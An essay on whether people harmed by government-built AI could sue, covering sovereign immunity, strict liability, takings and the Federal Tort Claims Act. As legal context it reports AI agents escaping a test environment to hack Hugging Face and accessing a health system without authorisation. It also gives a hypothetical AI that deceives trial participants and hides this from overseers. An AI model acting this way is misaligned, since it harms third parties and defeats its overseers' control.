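# Suing Governments for Harm from the AI They Build

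## Government-built AI and the case for doubting liability

A person injured by a company's product can sue the company. To sue a government, the same person must also overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. Governments waive this immunity for many kinds of suits, normally by statute, and the waiver covers only what the statute allows. This has mattered little for artificial intelligence (AI) so far, because private companies build the most capable systems. It would matter a great deal if a government built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most human intellectual work, in its own laboratory, through a contractor or by taking over a company. The questions would then be whether people harmed by the system could sue, and whether the prospect of a lawsuit would make the officials in charge more careful.

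### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

Courts in California and Florida already have lawsuits before them over harm from privately built AI. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. About 700 AI agents (programs that use software tools to pursue a task on their own) escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

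Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 29 September. Its lawyers rely on California's computer-crime statute and on a newer provision, Civil Code section 1714.46, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the theory. Srinivasan points out in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (2026) that the provision leaves open who is liable when agents from three different companies together cause damage. LASST wants a court order that keeps OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and forces changes in how the company develops its models. The harm it claims for itself is slight, namely that it had to divert resources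 to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On 28 September he filed a motion tied to that suit, asking the judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval (FOX 13, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). His reasons include the Hugging Face break-in and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department system, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. AI executives had been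 calling for governments to work together on safety, and in the motion Uthmeier told OpenAI that he was "answering your cry for help" (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Hospital systems are among the targets he worries about, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Reports differ on the money he wants. NPR writes of "monetary damages"; Lecher, in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), writes of civil penalties; and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says he wants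 the company's profits from the risky practices. The difference matters because damages normally compensate for a loss, while penalties and forfeited profits need not go to anyone who suffered one. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court had tested his allegations when he filed, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes.

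Two state officials and a campaigning non-profit have brought the lawsuits so far, and they mostly want a judge to make OpenAI behave differently. None of the three owned a computer that the agents broke into. Those harmed more directly could also sue. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) lists breached companies, their workers, customers whose data leaked and even shareholders as possible claimants.

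Suppose a US government agency had been running the same agents, with the same hole in the test environment and the same victim. OpenAI has to argue about what it did, but the agency's lawyers could first argue that, whatever the facts, the government never agreed to answer this kind of claim. California's new provision would not help the victim overcome that argument, because it removes the defense that the AI acted alone but does not supply the government's consent to be sued.

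### Fault, strict liability and damages

Accident victims usually rely on tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim damages. The usual ground for a claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, which the injured person has to prove. Keith lists what they must show in *Panel* (2026), a report on a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion of rogue agents: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Vox's *Can the courts save us from dangerous AI?* gives the example of a driver who hits someone. The driver is liable if the cause was bad driving, but not if it was a heart attack.

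Under strict liability, the heart attack would be no excuse, because a defendant pays for the harm even after taking every reasonable care. American courts reserve this rule for a short list of activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out, such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals. To decide whether a new activity belongs on the list, they can weigh six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* (2026) lists them: how high the risk is, how bad the harm would be, whether the risk can be eliminated, how common the activity is, whether it suits its surroundings, and what it is worth to the community.

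Damages also come in two sorts. Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss. Punitive damages go beyond it, to punish the defendant or deter others.

An AI developer and its customers get most of the benefit of a more capable system, while strangers who had no say carry most of the risk. Making the developer pay for the harm shifts that risk back to the developer and gives it a reason to spend on safety before release. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes this as a direct financial incentive. DT Next's editorial *Product liability* says that liability "speaks to corporations in a language they understand: money", and cites makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids that changed their ways after lawsuits. Those defendants were all businesses, and the theory in this form assumes a defendant that minds losing money.

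### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has done more than most to turn this reasoning into policy proposals for AI. He wants strict liability for the most capable AI systems and punitive damages for near misses.

The July break-in shows why Weil thinks negligence falls short. If an OpenAI employee had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, the company would have been automatically liable, because an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. But an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person with duties of its own, so a plaintiff has to show that humans were careless. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil doubts that this would be easy, because OpenAI had written rules forbidding such conduct, trained the models to follow them, and put the models in an isolated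 environment. Bonta takes the opposite view of the same facts and calls the incident "entirely foreseeable". Weil thinks strict liability is meant for dangers that remain despite reasonable precautions.

His second reason is that strict liability rewards developers for inventing better safety methods. A developer facing only negligence claims avoids liability by doing what careful developers already do, so it gains nothing in court by inventing something better. The greatest need is for new methods, because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe.

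Strict liability alone still fails for the largest harms. A catastrophe could cost far more than the developer owns, making it what lawyers call judgment-proof. Beyond that point, the developer wouldn't expect to pay more for creating extra danger. In the worst case, no working court would be left to give judgment. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages earlier, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done enormous harm. Courts would scale these damages to the harm the potential catastrophe would have caused.

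He works through an example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). An AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is

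0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

or $20 million in punitive damages for each participant, on top of the $100,000.

That is 200 times the compensatory award. Weil concedes that courts have been reluctant to allow high multiples, and that existing doctrine requires malice or recklessness, which few AI plaintiffs could prove. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change both. The $2 billion also gives a developer the right incentive only if it can count on paying whenever it takes such a risk. If one risky deployment in ten ended in a successful lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion to give the same incentive. Someone must also estimate the 0.2%. Weil admits that this is hard, but replies that any regulator must make a similar estimate, at least implicitly, and must do so before a failure has shown how the system fails.

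To back this up, he would have legislatures require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy its model.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, that tort law should have a smaller role than Weil had given it in an earlier academic paper on catastrophic risk. In Weil's summary, they argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper administrative regulation arrives, because it handles very large harms poorly and its doctrines change too slowly for the technology. Weil says they also argue that strict liability could hold back innovation, and that some developers will act carelessly whatever liability they might face later.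 They suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. It capped the liability of nuclear operators, required them to buy insurance up to the cap, and left the public to bear any losses above it.

Weil replies that legislatures can enact his rules in advance, which answers the objection about slowness, and that insurers will be cautious where developers are not. He also says that strict liability, properly applied, discourages only those innovations whose risks exceed their benefits. He objects most to the nuclear model. He argues that its cap on liability makes sense for compensating victims but removes the pressure on developers at the point where risks become catastrophic.

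Both sides agree that existing tort law does not deter the very largest harms, and Weil is defending a reformed law that no legislature had enacted when he wrote. They still disagree about whether a regulator beforehand or a jury afterwards can better judge the risk. Weil also accepts that his scheme needs warning shots, meaning accidents small enough to pay for, and that it fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe. If OpenAI really lost control of its agents more than 80 times, there have been plenty of warning shots as of 2026, but few injured plaintiffs.

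### Why governments might be different

For all his enthusiasm, Weil makes an exception for governments. He set it out in August 2024, in a short post called *The limits of liability*, and the argument goes roughly like this:

- By default, the law shields many governments from liability.
- Legislators who write new AI liability statutes will often go on exempting government bodies.
- Even where a government waives its immunity, the prospect of liability is unlikely to sway its officials, because they respond more to political than to economic incentives.
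- So liability is a weak tool if governments nationalise the major AI laboratories.

He adds that liability will also do little to restrain officials who merely use AI that private companies have built.

Weil makes the argument in one paragraph and offers no evidence for it there. Anyone can check the claim that the law shields governments, though it needs qualifying for the United States, which has consented to many tort suits since 1946. The claim about what legislators will do next is a forecast. The argument depends most on the claim about how officials behave. A legislature could waive immunity, but a waiver would not make officials more careful if they do not care about damages paid from public funds.

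Officials who respond more to politics than to money can still respond to lawsuits, since losing one may bring headlines and hearings as well as a bill. And even if Weil is entirely right about deterrence, injured people still need compensation. Weil himself separates compensation from deterrence when he criticizes the cap on nuclear liability.

In his *Lawfare* piece of the same month, Weil concedes that private-law remedies start to break down under nationalisation, but says that most forms of administrative regulation do too. The exception is therefore not a reason to rely on a regulator instead, because one arm of a government would be policing another.

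His July 2026 article on the Hugging Face break-in does not change the exception. It is only about companies, and he proposes damages when the developer can pay and insurance when it cannot. He does not discuss what would replace these remedies for a government department.

### What a government project could look like

"The government builds it" covers several arrangements, and an injured person would face a different defendant in each.

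- An agency runs the laboratory itself, with its own employees at the keyboards.
- An agency owns the laboratory and pays a company or a university to run it. The US Department of Energy works this way at most of its national laboratories.
- The government takes over a private laboratory. The company might survive as a corporation with a new owner, or disappear into a department.
- A public university belonging to one of the fifty US states builds the system. State governments have an immunity of their own, separate from the federal one.
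- A foreign state builds it, and the harm crosses a border.
- Several states build it together through an international body, much as European countries set up CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva.

A government might want to build AI itself for several reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a Vox journalist, "It's a real weird thing that this is not a government project." He meant that people at the leading companies believe they are creating something that could decide humanity's future, which is odd to leave to firms with products to sell. Security is another reason. Weil, who does not advocate nationalisation, grants that private laboratories may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign state, though the remedy he has in mind is government help with cybersecurity. Competition may be a third. Uthmeier writes in his motion that the companies say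 they cannot stop unless the government forces them to. A single public owner would have no domestic rivals, though it would still have foreign ones.

The case against a government takeover begins with Weil's observation that it would put the developer beyond the reach of the private lawsuits and regulators that now constrain it. Public management doesn't guarantee containment either. The British government's AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorized actions during its own test runs.

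American officials spent the autumn of 2026 trying to restrain private owners, and public ownership is not among the reported aims of any of the three suits. The major companies also signed a White House-organised agreement on responsible development, which NPR describes as non-binding. So nationalisation is still only a possibility, but contractor-run laboratories need no new policy, because the United States already has them.

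### The hospital case

A hypothetical accident allows each legal rule to be tested on the same facts. A contractor runs a laboratory for the US Department of Energy. An AI system being tested there reaches the internet and disables hospitals in Ohio and in Ontario, Canada. Thirty patients die, and losses total $2 billion.

The accident has two versions, which differ only in how the system came to be connected to outside networks. In version A, a binding directive required the laboratory to isolate the system, and nobody followed it. In version B, there was no such directive, and officials weighed speed against safety and chose a live connection.

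If a private company had been testing the system for its own purposes, the families would argue negligence in both versions. In version A, the ignored directive would be strong evidence. In version B, the company could argue that its choice was reasonable, but it would not be protected merely because its managers had thought about safety before choosing speed. Under Weil's rules, the families would not need to prove carelessness in either version, and a jury that believed the escape could easily have led to something much worse could add punitive damages to the $2 billion.

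## Immunity and consent in American constitutional law

The families in the hospital case could prove every fact in version A and still lose if no statute allowed their kind of claim. Sovereign immunity limits a court's power to hear the case, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Sherwood* (1941). Only Congress can consent for the United States. An Energy Department official cannot consent to the suit, even if he thinks the families deserve a hearing, and a government lawyer does not waive immunity by forgetting to raise it.

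Immunity means the families cannot get a court to make the government pay, but it does not make the conduct lawful. The laboratory still broke its directive, and the department can still discipline whoever ignored it.

### Why a government may refuse to be sued

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the best-known defense of the rule in *Kawananakoa v. Polyblank* (1907), a mortgage dispute over land that the Territory of Hawaii had come to own in part. He wrote that there can be "no legal right as against the authority that makes the law". On this view, a right to damages exists because a lawmaker created it, so the lawmaker can exempt itself. Peterson and Van Der Weide (1997), in *Susceptible to Faulty Analysis*, cite the passage as an example of the older maxim that the king can do no wrong, which they call a legal fiction. Holmes, however, insisted that the rule did not rest on any "obsolete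 theory".

His logic works only where the defendant made the law in question. Congress did not make the Constitution that limits it, and states do not make the federal statutes they break. It is also not obvious why a laboratory should benefit from this logic, because Congress makes federal law and the Department of Energy, which would be running the AI system, mostly does not.

The Supreme Court relied on a different idea, the dignity of the states, in *Alden v. Maine* (1999). A group of probation officers sued Maine in its own courts for overtime they said it owed them under a federal wage law. The Court rejected the suit by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the states kept the dignity of sovereigns when they joined the Union, and that letting private people sue them against their will is inconsistent with that dignity. In dissent, Justice David Souter applied Holmes's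 reasoning and argued that Maine could not claim to be the authority on which the officers' rights depended, because it had not written the federal wage law.

A state's dignity is a weak reason to deny compensation to people it has injured. Paying for harm it caused hardly degrades a state, and other states and the federal government can already sue it.

The third justification for immunity is that it protects public money. An unexpected judgment takes funds that elected representatives meant for something else. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Recalibrates Sovereign Immunity for State-Created Entities* (2026) lists two things that immunity guards against, this risk to the treasury and the affront to the sovereign. The early American states had reason to worry about the risk, because they owed large debts from the Revolutionary War. For the federal government today, it depends on the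 size of the accident. The government spends around $7 trillion a year, so the $2 billion lost in the hospital case would be about 0.03% of annual spending. A catastrophe costing trillions would threaten the treasury, but a cap on damages would protect it without turning away every claimant.

Critics also point out that the Constitution never mentions federal immunity. Article III gives federal courts power over controversies "to which the United States shall be a Party", and those words are not limited to cases the government brings. The law professor Erwin Chemerinsky built on this point in *Against Sovereign Immunity* (2001), arguing that a judge-made immunity cannot override a written constitution that promises due process, and that it conflicts with the principle that nobody is above the law.

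Defenders of immunity reply that the founders took it for granted and saw no need to write it down. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist No. 81* that it is inherent in sovereignty that an individual cannot sue a government without its consent, although he was reassuring the states about their debts, not discussing the federal government. Defenders also cite the Constitution's text. The Appropriations Clause forbids anyone to draw money from the Treasury except under a law passed by Congress, so a court cannot pay a claimant with funds that Congress has not approved. Congress also decides what cases the lower federal courts may hear.

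The appropriations argument is the best of these, but it explains only why a judgment might go unpaid, not why a court should be unable to declare that the government owes the money. The dispute mostly has little practical effect for now, because the Supreme Court has treated federal immunity as settled since the nineteenth century, and changes have come from Congress. The most important change for accidents is the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946, in which the United States agreed to accept liability for certain wrongs of its employees (Jaicomo and Bidwell, 2025, *Through the Federal Accountability Looking Glass*).

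### States and cities

State immunity rests partly on the Constitution's text. In *Chisholm v. Georgia* (1793), the Supreme Court let a South Carolina creditor's executor sue Georgia over an unpaid bill for wartime supplies. In response, the states had ratified the Eleventh Amendment by 1795. It denies federal courts power over suits against a state by citizens of another state or of a foreign country.

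Read literally, the Eleventh Amendment does not stop people from suing their own state in federal court. A Louisiana man sued his state after it stopped paying interest on its bonds, but in *Hans v. Louisiana* (1890) the Supreme Court ruled that he could not. It reasoned that the states had always had a broader immunity, which the amendment merely restored. Most of the modern doctrine rests on this reasoning, which critics still dispute.

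*Seminole Tribe of Florida v. Florida* (1996) then held that Congress cannot use its power over commerce to abrogate this immunity, meaning to remove it without the state's consent. *Alden* extended the protection to a state's own courts, and *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019) extended it to the courts of other states. A private claimant therefore has no court in which to sue an unwilling state, unless Congress has acted under one of a few powers that the Court treats differently.

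| Power that Congress uses | Leading case | Can Congress authorize private damages suits against an unwilling state? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating commerce | *Seminole Tribe* (1996) | No |
| Granting patents | *Florida Prepaid v. College Savings Bank* (1999) | No |
| Enforcing the Fourteenth Amendment | *Fitzpatrick v. Bitzer* (1976) | Yes, if the remedy is proportionate to constitutional violations by states |
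| Bankruptcy | *Central Virginia Community College v. Katz* (2006) | Yes |
| Building and maintaining the armed forces | *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022) | Yes |

The Fourteenth Amendment is an exception because it came after the Eleventh, limits the states directly and gives Congress power to enforce those limits. The last two exceptions in the table rest on the theory that, by ratifying the Constitution, the states consented to give up their immunity wherever a federal power would otherwise be incomplete. The Court applied this theory to land in *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021). A gas company held a federal certificate that let it take property for a pipeline, and the Court allowed it to bring the necessary proceedings against New Jersey, which owned some of the land. *PennEast* and *Torres* were both decided by five votes to four.

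Cities and counties have no such constitutional immunity, even though states create them. In *Northern Insurance Company v. Chatham County* (2006), a county drawbridge in Georgia malfunctioned and struck a boat, and the Court let the boat's insurer sue. A city that ran its own AI laboratory would also lack constitutional immunity. It might still be protected by state statutes, which often limit tort claims against local governments. National Law Review notes that the Court's 2026 ruling on state-created bodies does not affect those statutes.

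### When a public body counts as the state

Bodies such as universities, port authorities and transit agencies do much public work, but they are neither state departments nor cities. Each shares its state's immunity only if it is an "arm of the state". Lower courts had used lists of three, four or six factors to decide which bodies qualify, and they disagreed about whether the same defendants did.

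New Jersey Transit, which runs buses and trains, was one of them. In 2017 one of its buses hit Jeffrey Colt as he crossed a street in Manhattan. The next year another hit a car in Pennsylvania in which Cedric Galette was riding. Each man sued in the state where he was hurt, and the agency claimed New Jersey's immunity in both cases. New York's highest court let Colt's case continue, while Pennsylvania's dismissed Galette's. On 4 March 2026 the Supreme Court decided unanimously, in *Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corporation*, that both men could sue. Howe, in *Supreme Court rules that New Jersey Transit can be sued in other states*, attributes the result to New Jersey law, under which the agency is a corporation with ordinary corporate powers and the state is not liable for its debts.

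New Jersey had also called the agency an "instrumentality of the State", and the governor could appoint and remove board members and veto the board's decisions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the label little weight. She was wary of using control as a test because a state ultimately controls every body it creates, including cities. The agency's public purpose did not help it either. According to Mondaq's *Structure Over Labels* (2026), the Court observed that such services move between public and private hands, and that New Jersey's own buses and trains had once been private.

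Five months later a federal appeals court applied the ruling to a university. The University of Washington had dismissed 22 workers who refused a COVID-19 vaccine, according to Santiago (2026), in *Court says University of Washington can't be sued over vaccine firings*. They sued under a civil-rights statute that reaches only a "person", a word that does not cover states or their arms. Judge Tallman (2026), in *Nilsen v. University of Washington*, took three factors from *Galette* and ranked them:

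1. how state law structures the body, which matters most
2. whether the state is formally liable for judgments against it
3. how much control the state has over it, which matters least

The workers pointed out that Washington's territorial legislature had founded the university in 1863 as a corporation that could "sue and be sued". But after Washington became a state in 1889, its legislature passed an act in 1890 establishing a university without the corporate wording. Tallman concluded that the 1890 act had created a new institution, and the court held that this new institution was an arm of the state. So whether an employee could sue in the twenty-first century depended partly on the wording of the 1890 act.

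A state that wants immunity for an AI laboratory could make it an unincorporated agency and pass a statute making the state formally liable for judgments against it, an approach that Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Clarifies "Arm-of-the-State" Doctrine* advises public bodies to consider. Oddly, by promising to pay any judgment, the state makes it less likely that a court can award one. If the state instead protects its treasury by setting up a separate corporation, it exposes that corporation to lawsuits. *Alabama college's spinoff company faces wrongful death claim* (Fisher, 2026) reports that the separate entity the University of South Alabama created to manage its hospital cannot claim governmental immunity.

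The question could come up in the hospital case, because the contractor running a Department of Energy laboratory may be a public university. In *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), a physicist sued the university over a job offer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory that the university then ran for the department. The department had agreed to cover the university's losses, so a judgment would have cost California nothing. The Supreme Court held that the university kept its immunity despite this agreement, because immunity depended on the state's legal liability, not on who would finally pay. Under *Galette*, that rule still holds, but courts must also presume that a corporation is separate from its state. The University of California is a corporation under the state's constitution, so the families' lawyers would certainly argue that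 it does not share the state's immunity.

### A state university under a strict liability statute

Suppose Congress makes every AI developer, expressly including state universities, strictly liable for harm to outsiders. It relies on its power to regulate commerce among the states, as it does for most economic legislation. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a similar Rhode Island bill, S0358, which would have made developers pay for injuries to non-users whenever an AI system did something that would be negligent or intentional in a human, even if the developer had taken considerable care. The federal law would go further by imposing liability even when the same conduct by a human would be neither negligent nor intentional.

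Then a state university organised like Washington's tests a model that gets onto the internet and wipes the records of a private clinic across the state border. The clinic loses $50 million.

The commerce power almost certainly allows Congress to impose the duty on the university, just as it allowed the wage law that Maine had to obey in *Alden*. But the clinic cannot enforce the duty by suing for damages. *Seminole Tribe* bars the suit in federal court, *Alden* bars it in the courts of the university's state, and *Hyatt* bars it in the courts of the clinic's own state. However clearly Congress drafts the statute, it cannot use the commerce power to authorize the suit.

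The answer would have been different in the early 1990s. In *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas* (1989), a company wanted Pennsylvania to pay part of the cost of cleaning up coal tar under the federal Superfund law, which courts read as imposing strict liability for pollution. The Court allowed the claim, holding that Congress could use its commerce power to override a state's immunity. *Seminole Tribe* overruled that decision seven years later. The clinic's claim resembles the one in *Union Gas*, except that the alleged harm comes from an AI system instead of coal tar.

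The Fourteenth Amendment would not save the statute. It lets Congress provide remedies for unconstitutional conduct by states, and the Court has held that an official's negligence does not deprive anyone of property in the constitutional sense. In *Florida Prepaid*, the Court rejected a law that made states pay for patent infringement because Congress had found no pattern of states infringing patents without offering a remedy. A law that makes a university pay for accidents nobody could have prevented has even less to do with constitutional violations. Immunity already protects state universities from some damages claims. In May 2026 a federal judge held that it barred a surgeon's claim for money damages against the University of Connecticut under the Americans with Disabilities Act, even though that Act expressly names the states, as Keller (2026) reports in *UConn Escapes Surgeon's ADA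 Damages Claim In Bias Suit*.

Congress's war powers are more promising, though nobody has tested them in a suit over harm from government-built AI. Le Roy Torres, an army reservist and Texas state trooper, came home from Iraq with lungs damaged by smoke from burn pits. He sued Texas under a federal law that protects returning soldiers, saying the state would not give him a job he could still do. The Supreme Court held that the states had given up their immunity to such suits, because Congress needs complete power to build and maintain the armed forces.

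Congress might therefore write a narrower statute that covers only laboratories developing AI for the military. Developing weapons is part of building armed forces, and a university that joins a defense program could hardly argue that the program is outside Congress's power. The university would reply that the statute in *Torres* helped the army recruit, whereas paying a clinic for lost records adds nothing to military strength and might discourage universities from taking part. Congress would then have to show that liability makes the program safer or keeps the public willing to tolerate it.

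That argument might win, but the precedent was decided five to four, so it would be unwise to count on winning. A general law covering all AI developers would be much less likely to be upheld, even if Congress called AI a matter of national security. In *Woods v. Miller* (1948), the Court let Congress use its war powers to control rents after the Second World War had ended, but warned that if those powers reached every effect of war, they could justify almost any law. A national security justification for regulating AI raises a similar concern, because nearly every industry has some bearing on defense.

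The clinic would have other routes to payment:

- The state can consent. Washington already accepts liability for its torts as if it were a private person, although a state that agrees to suits in its own courts doesn't thereby agree to suits in federal court.
- Congress can attach consent to money. Universities that take certain federal funds already give up immunity to some discrimination claims, and Congress could set similar terms for grants of computing power.
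- The United States can sue the state itself, since states have no immunity against the federal government. A statute could let the attorney general recover the clinic's losses and pass them on.

Selling the model would not count as consent. The Court rejected that idea in *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), where a state body was competing directly with a private bank and still kept its immunity. (A judge can also order state officials to stop breaking federal law, but such an order does not pay for harm already done.)

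### How plain the consent must be

Congress can waive the United States' immunity from lawsuits, but a vaguely worded statute may fail to do so. Courts find a waiver only when the text of the statute makes it unmistakable, and they resolve doubts in the government's favor. They apply a similar test when Congress tries to remove the states' immunity. Two Supreme Court cases show how much can depend on the definition of a single word.

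In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a federal agency could not ask the Patent Office to review a patent under a statute that lets "a person" other than the owner do so. A company had accused the Postal Service of using its patented method for handling undeliverable mail, and the Postal Service had asked the Patent Office to cancel the patent. The statute did not define "person", so the Court applied its long-standing presumption that the word does not include the government. The presumption hurt the Postal Service in this case, but it would protect an agency under a statute that makes persons liable.

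Reginald Kirtz had repaid a loan from a branch of the Department of Agriculture, but the department kept telling a credit-reporting company that his payments were overdue, which damaged his credit rating. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which makes "any person" liable for willful or negligent violations and expressly defines "person" to include a government agency. In *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that these two provisions together waived sovereign immunity, and that Congress did not have to add a separate sentence saying so.

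The definition of "person" in a statute could therefore decide whether a federal AI laboratory is liable for its accidents. If an AI liability act made "any person who develops" a system liable and left "person" undefined, federal laboratories would not be covered. Adding "including any agency of the United States" would cover them. Similar wording for state agencies would satisfy the clear-statement rule, but it would still fail under *Seminole Tribe* unless Congress had a power that allowed it to override state immunity.

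The Supreme Court has held that a county is a "person" under the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the federal government, but that a state is not. An AI statute that refers only to "persons" might therefore cover a city's laboratory but not a state's.

### Whether AI laws leave governments out

The frontier AI laws passed so far offer considerable support for Weil's forecast about exemptions for government bodies, although they mostly concern transparency and safety plans rather than compensation.

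California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained or begun to train a sufficiently large model. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue, a test that fits poorly with an agency funded by appropriations. The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can seek its penalties, so it would give an injured patient no new claim, even against a private company.

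An earlier California bill, SB 1047, did set an explicit boundary by ending its definition of a person with "any other nongovernmental organization", which would have excluded public agencies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature used much the same definition in the first version of the RAISE Act, its law on frontier models, which it passed in June 2025. That version also excluded accredited colleges and universities, public or private, to the extent that they were doing academic research. Both the definition and the research exclusion might therefore have exempted the university in the thought experiment.

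The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is closer to what Weil has in mind. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective ones. Under *Return Mail*, a general reference to developers or persons would not cover a federal laboratory, because courts presume that such terms exclude the government unless Congress names it.

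Legislators can write laws that explicitly cover governments, as Texas did with its 2025 AI law. It forbids government bodies from using AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behavior or character. But the state's attorney general enforces the law, and people wronged by an agency cannot sue under it.

Weil's premise needs correcting because legislators can exempt governments without deciding to, or even thinking about them. They usually write with companies in mind and use the word "person", which courts have long presumed does not include the government. Some of these exemptions are probably accidents of drafting, which would make them easier to fix than a deliberate policy. Only Congress could fix the exemption in the hospital case, because a state legislature cannot consent to suits against the United States, however it defines "person".

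### Takings

The Constitution does require payment in one situation, when the government takes private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause entitles the owner to "just compensation" without proof of carelessness, and Congress cannot abolish that right by declining to waive immunity. The Tucker Act already lets owners sue the United States for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. States owe compensation too, but owners generally have to seek it in state courts.

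If a federal AI system destroyed a hospital's equipment, the hospital might therefore claim that the government had taken its property. A taking is normally deliberate, but courts extend the idea to some physical damage, especially flooding. In *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012), federal engineers had changed the release of water from a dam for several years, and the resulting floods killed timber downstream. The Supreme Court held that even temporary flooding could be a taking, and told courts to consider, among other things, whether the damage was the intended or foreseeable result of authorized government action. The federal appeals court that hears most of these cases asks whether the damage was the "direct, natural, or probable result" of such action, and leaves incidental injuries to tort law.

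Two flood cases show the limits of takings claims. When Hurricane Harvey struck Houston in 2017, water rose behind federal dams and flooded houses upstream. The Court of Federal Claims found a taking in 2019, because the government had designed the reservoirs to hold more water than the land it had bought could contain. Property owners near New Orleans lost their case over flooding from Hurricane Katrina, which they blamed on a federal shipping channel and the government's failure to maintain it. An appeals court held in 2018 that a failure to act could not be a taking and that the owners had not proved causation.

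In version A of the hospital case, the ignored directive would hurt a takings claim because it means nobody authorized the internet connection. Version B is better for the hospitals because officials chose the live connection. The hospitals would still have to show that the destruction of their equipment was a direct and probable result of that choice. If officials thought there was a 1% chance of an escape, they ran a serious risk, but courts have not recognised running such a risk as a taking of property.

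The clause also covers only property, so the thirty families would recover nothing under it for the deaths. It would work much better for the shareholders of a private AI laboratory that the government had taken over, because in that case the government would have intended to acquire the property it took.

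## What the Federal Tort Claims Act allows and excludes

The Takings Clause gives the thirty families nothing for the deaths, so to sue the United States they will have to use the FTCA. Before 1946 they would have had to ask Congress for a private bill, a statute that pays one named claimant. John Quincy Adams complained in 1832 that private claims took up half of Congress's time, and shortly before the FTCA passed there were as many as 2,300 in a single Congress, according to *Immunity for “Discretionary” Functions* (Bruno, 2012).

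The FTCA moved most of these claims to agencies and courts. *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government* (Sisk, 2025) reports that payments now approach $1 billion a year and go to thousands of people. The Act works well enough for accidents such as a postal truck hitting a cyclist, but its exceptions would be an obstacle to claims over an accident at a federal AI laboratory.

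### How a claim proceeds

The United States is liable under the FTCA for the negligent or wrongful acts of its employees at work, "in the same manner and to the same extent as a private individual" in similar circumstances. The Act contains no tort law of its own. Judges apply the law of the state where the employee acted or failed to act, a rule that H2O Open Casebook's *Duty III* quotes from the statute. That state's law includes its rules for choosing between its own law and another state's. If the laboratory were in New Mexico, the judge would begin with New Mexico's rules, which normally call for the law of the place of injury, and so would probably apply Ohio negligence law.

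A claim goes through four steps:

1. Within two years, the claimant files a written claim with the agency and names an exact sum.
2. The agency has six months to pay, settle or refuse. If it does nothing, the claimant can treat the silence as a refusal.
3. After a written refusal, the claimant has six months to sue in a federal district court, and normally cannot ask for more than the sum in the original claim.
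4. A judge tries the case without a jury.

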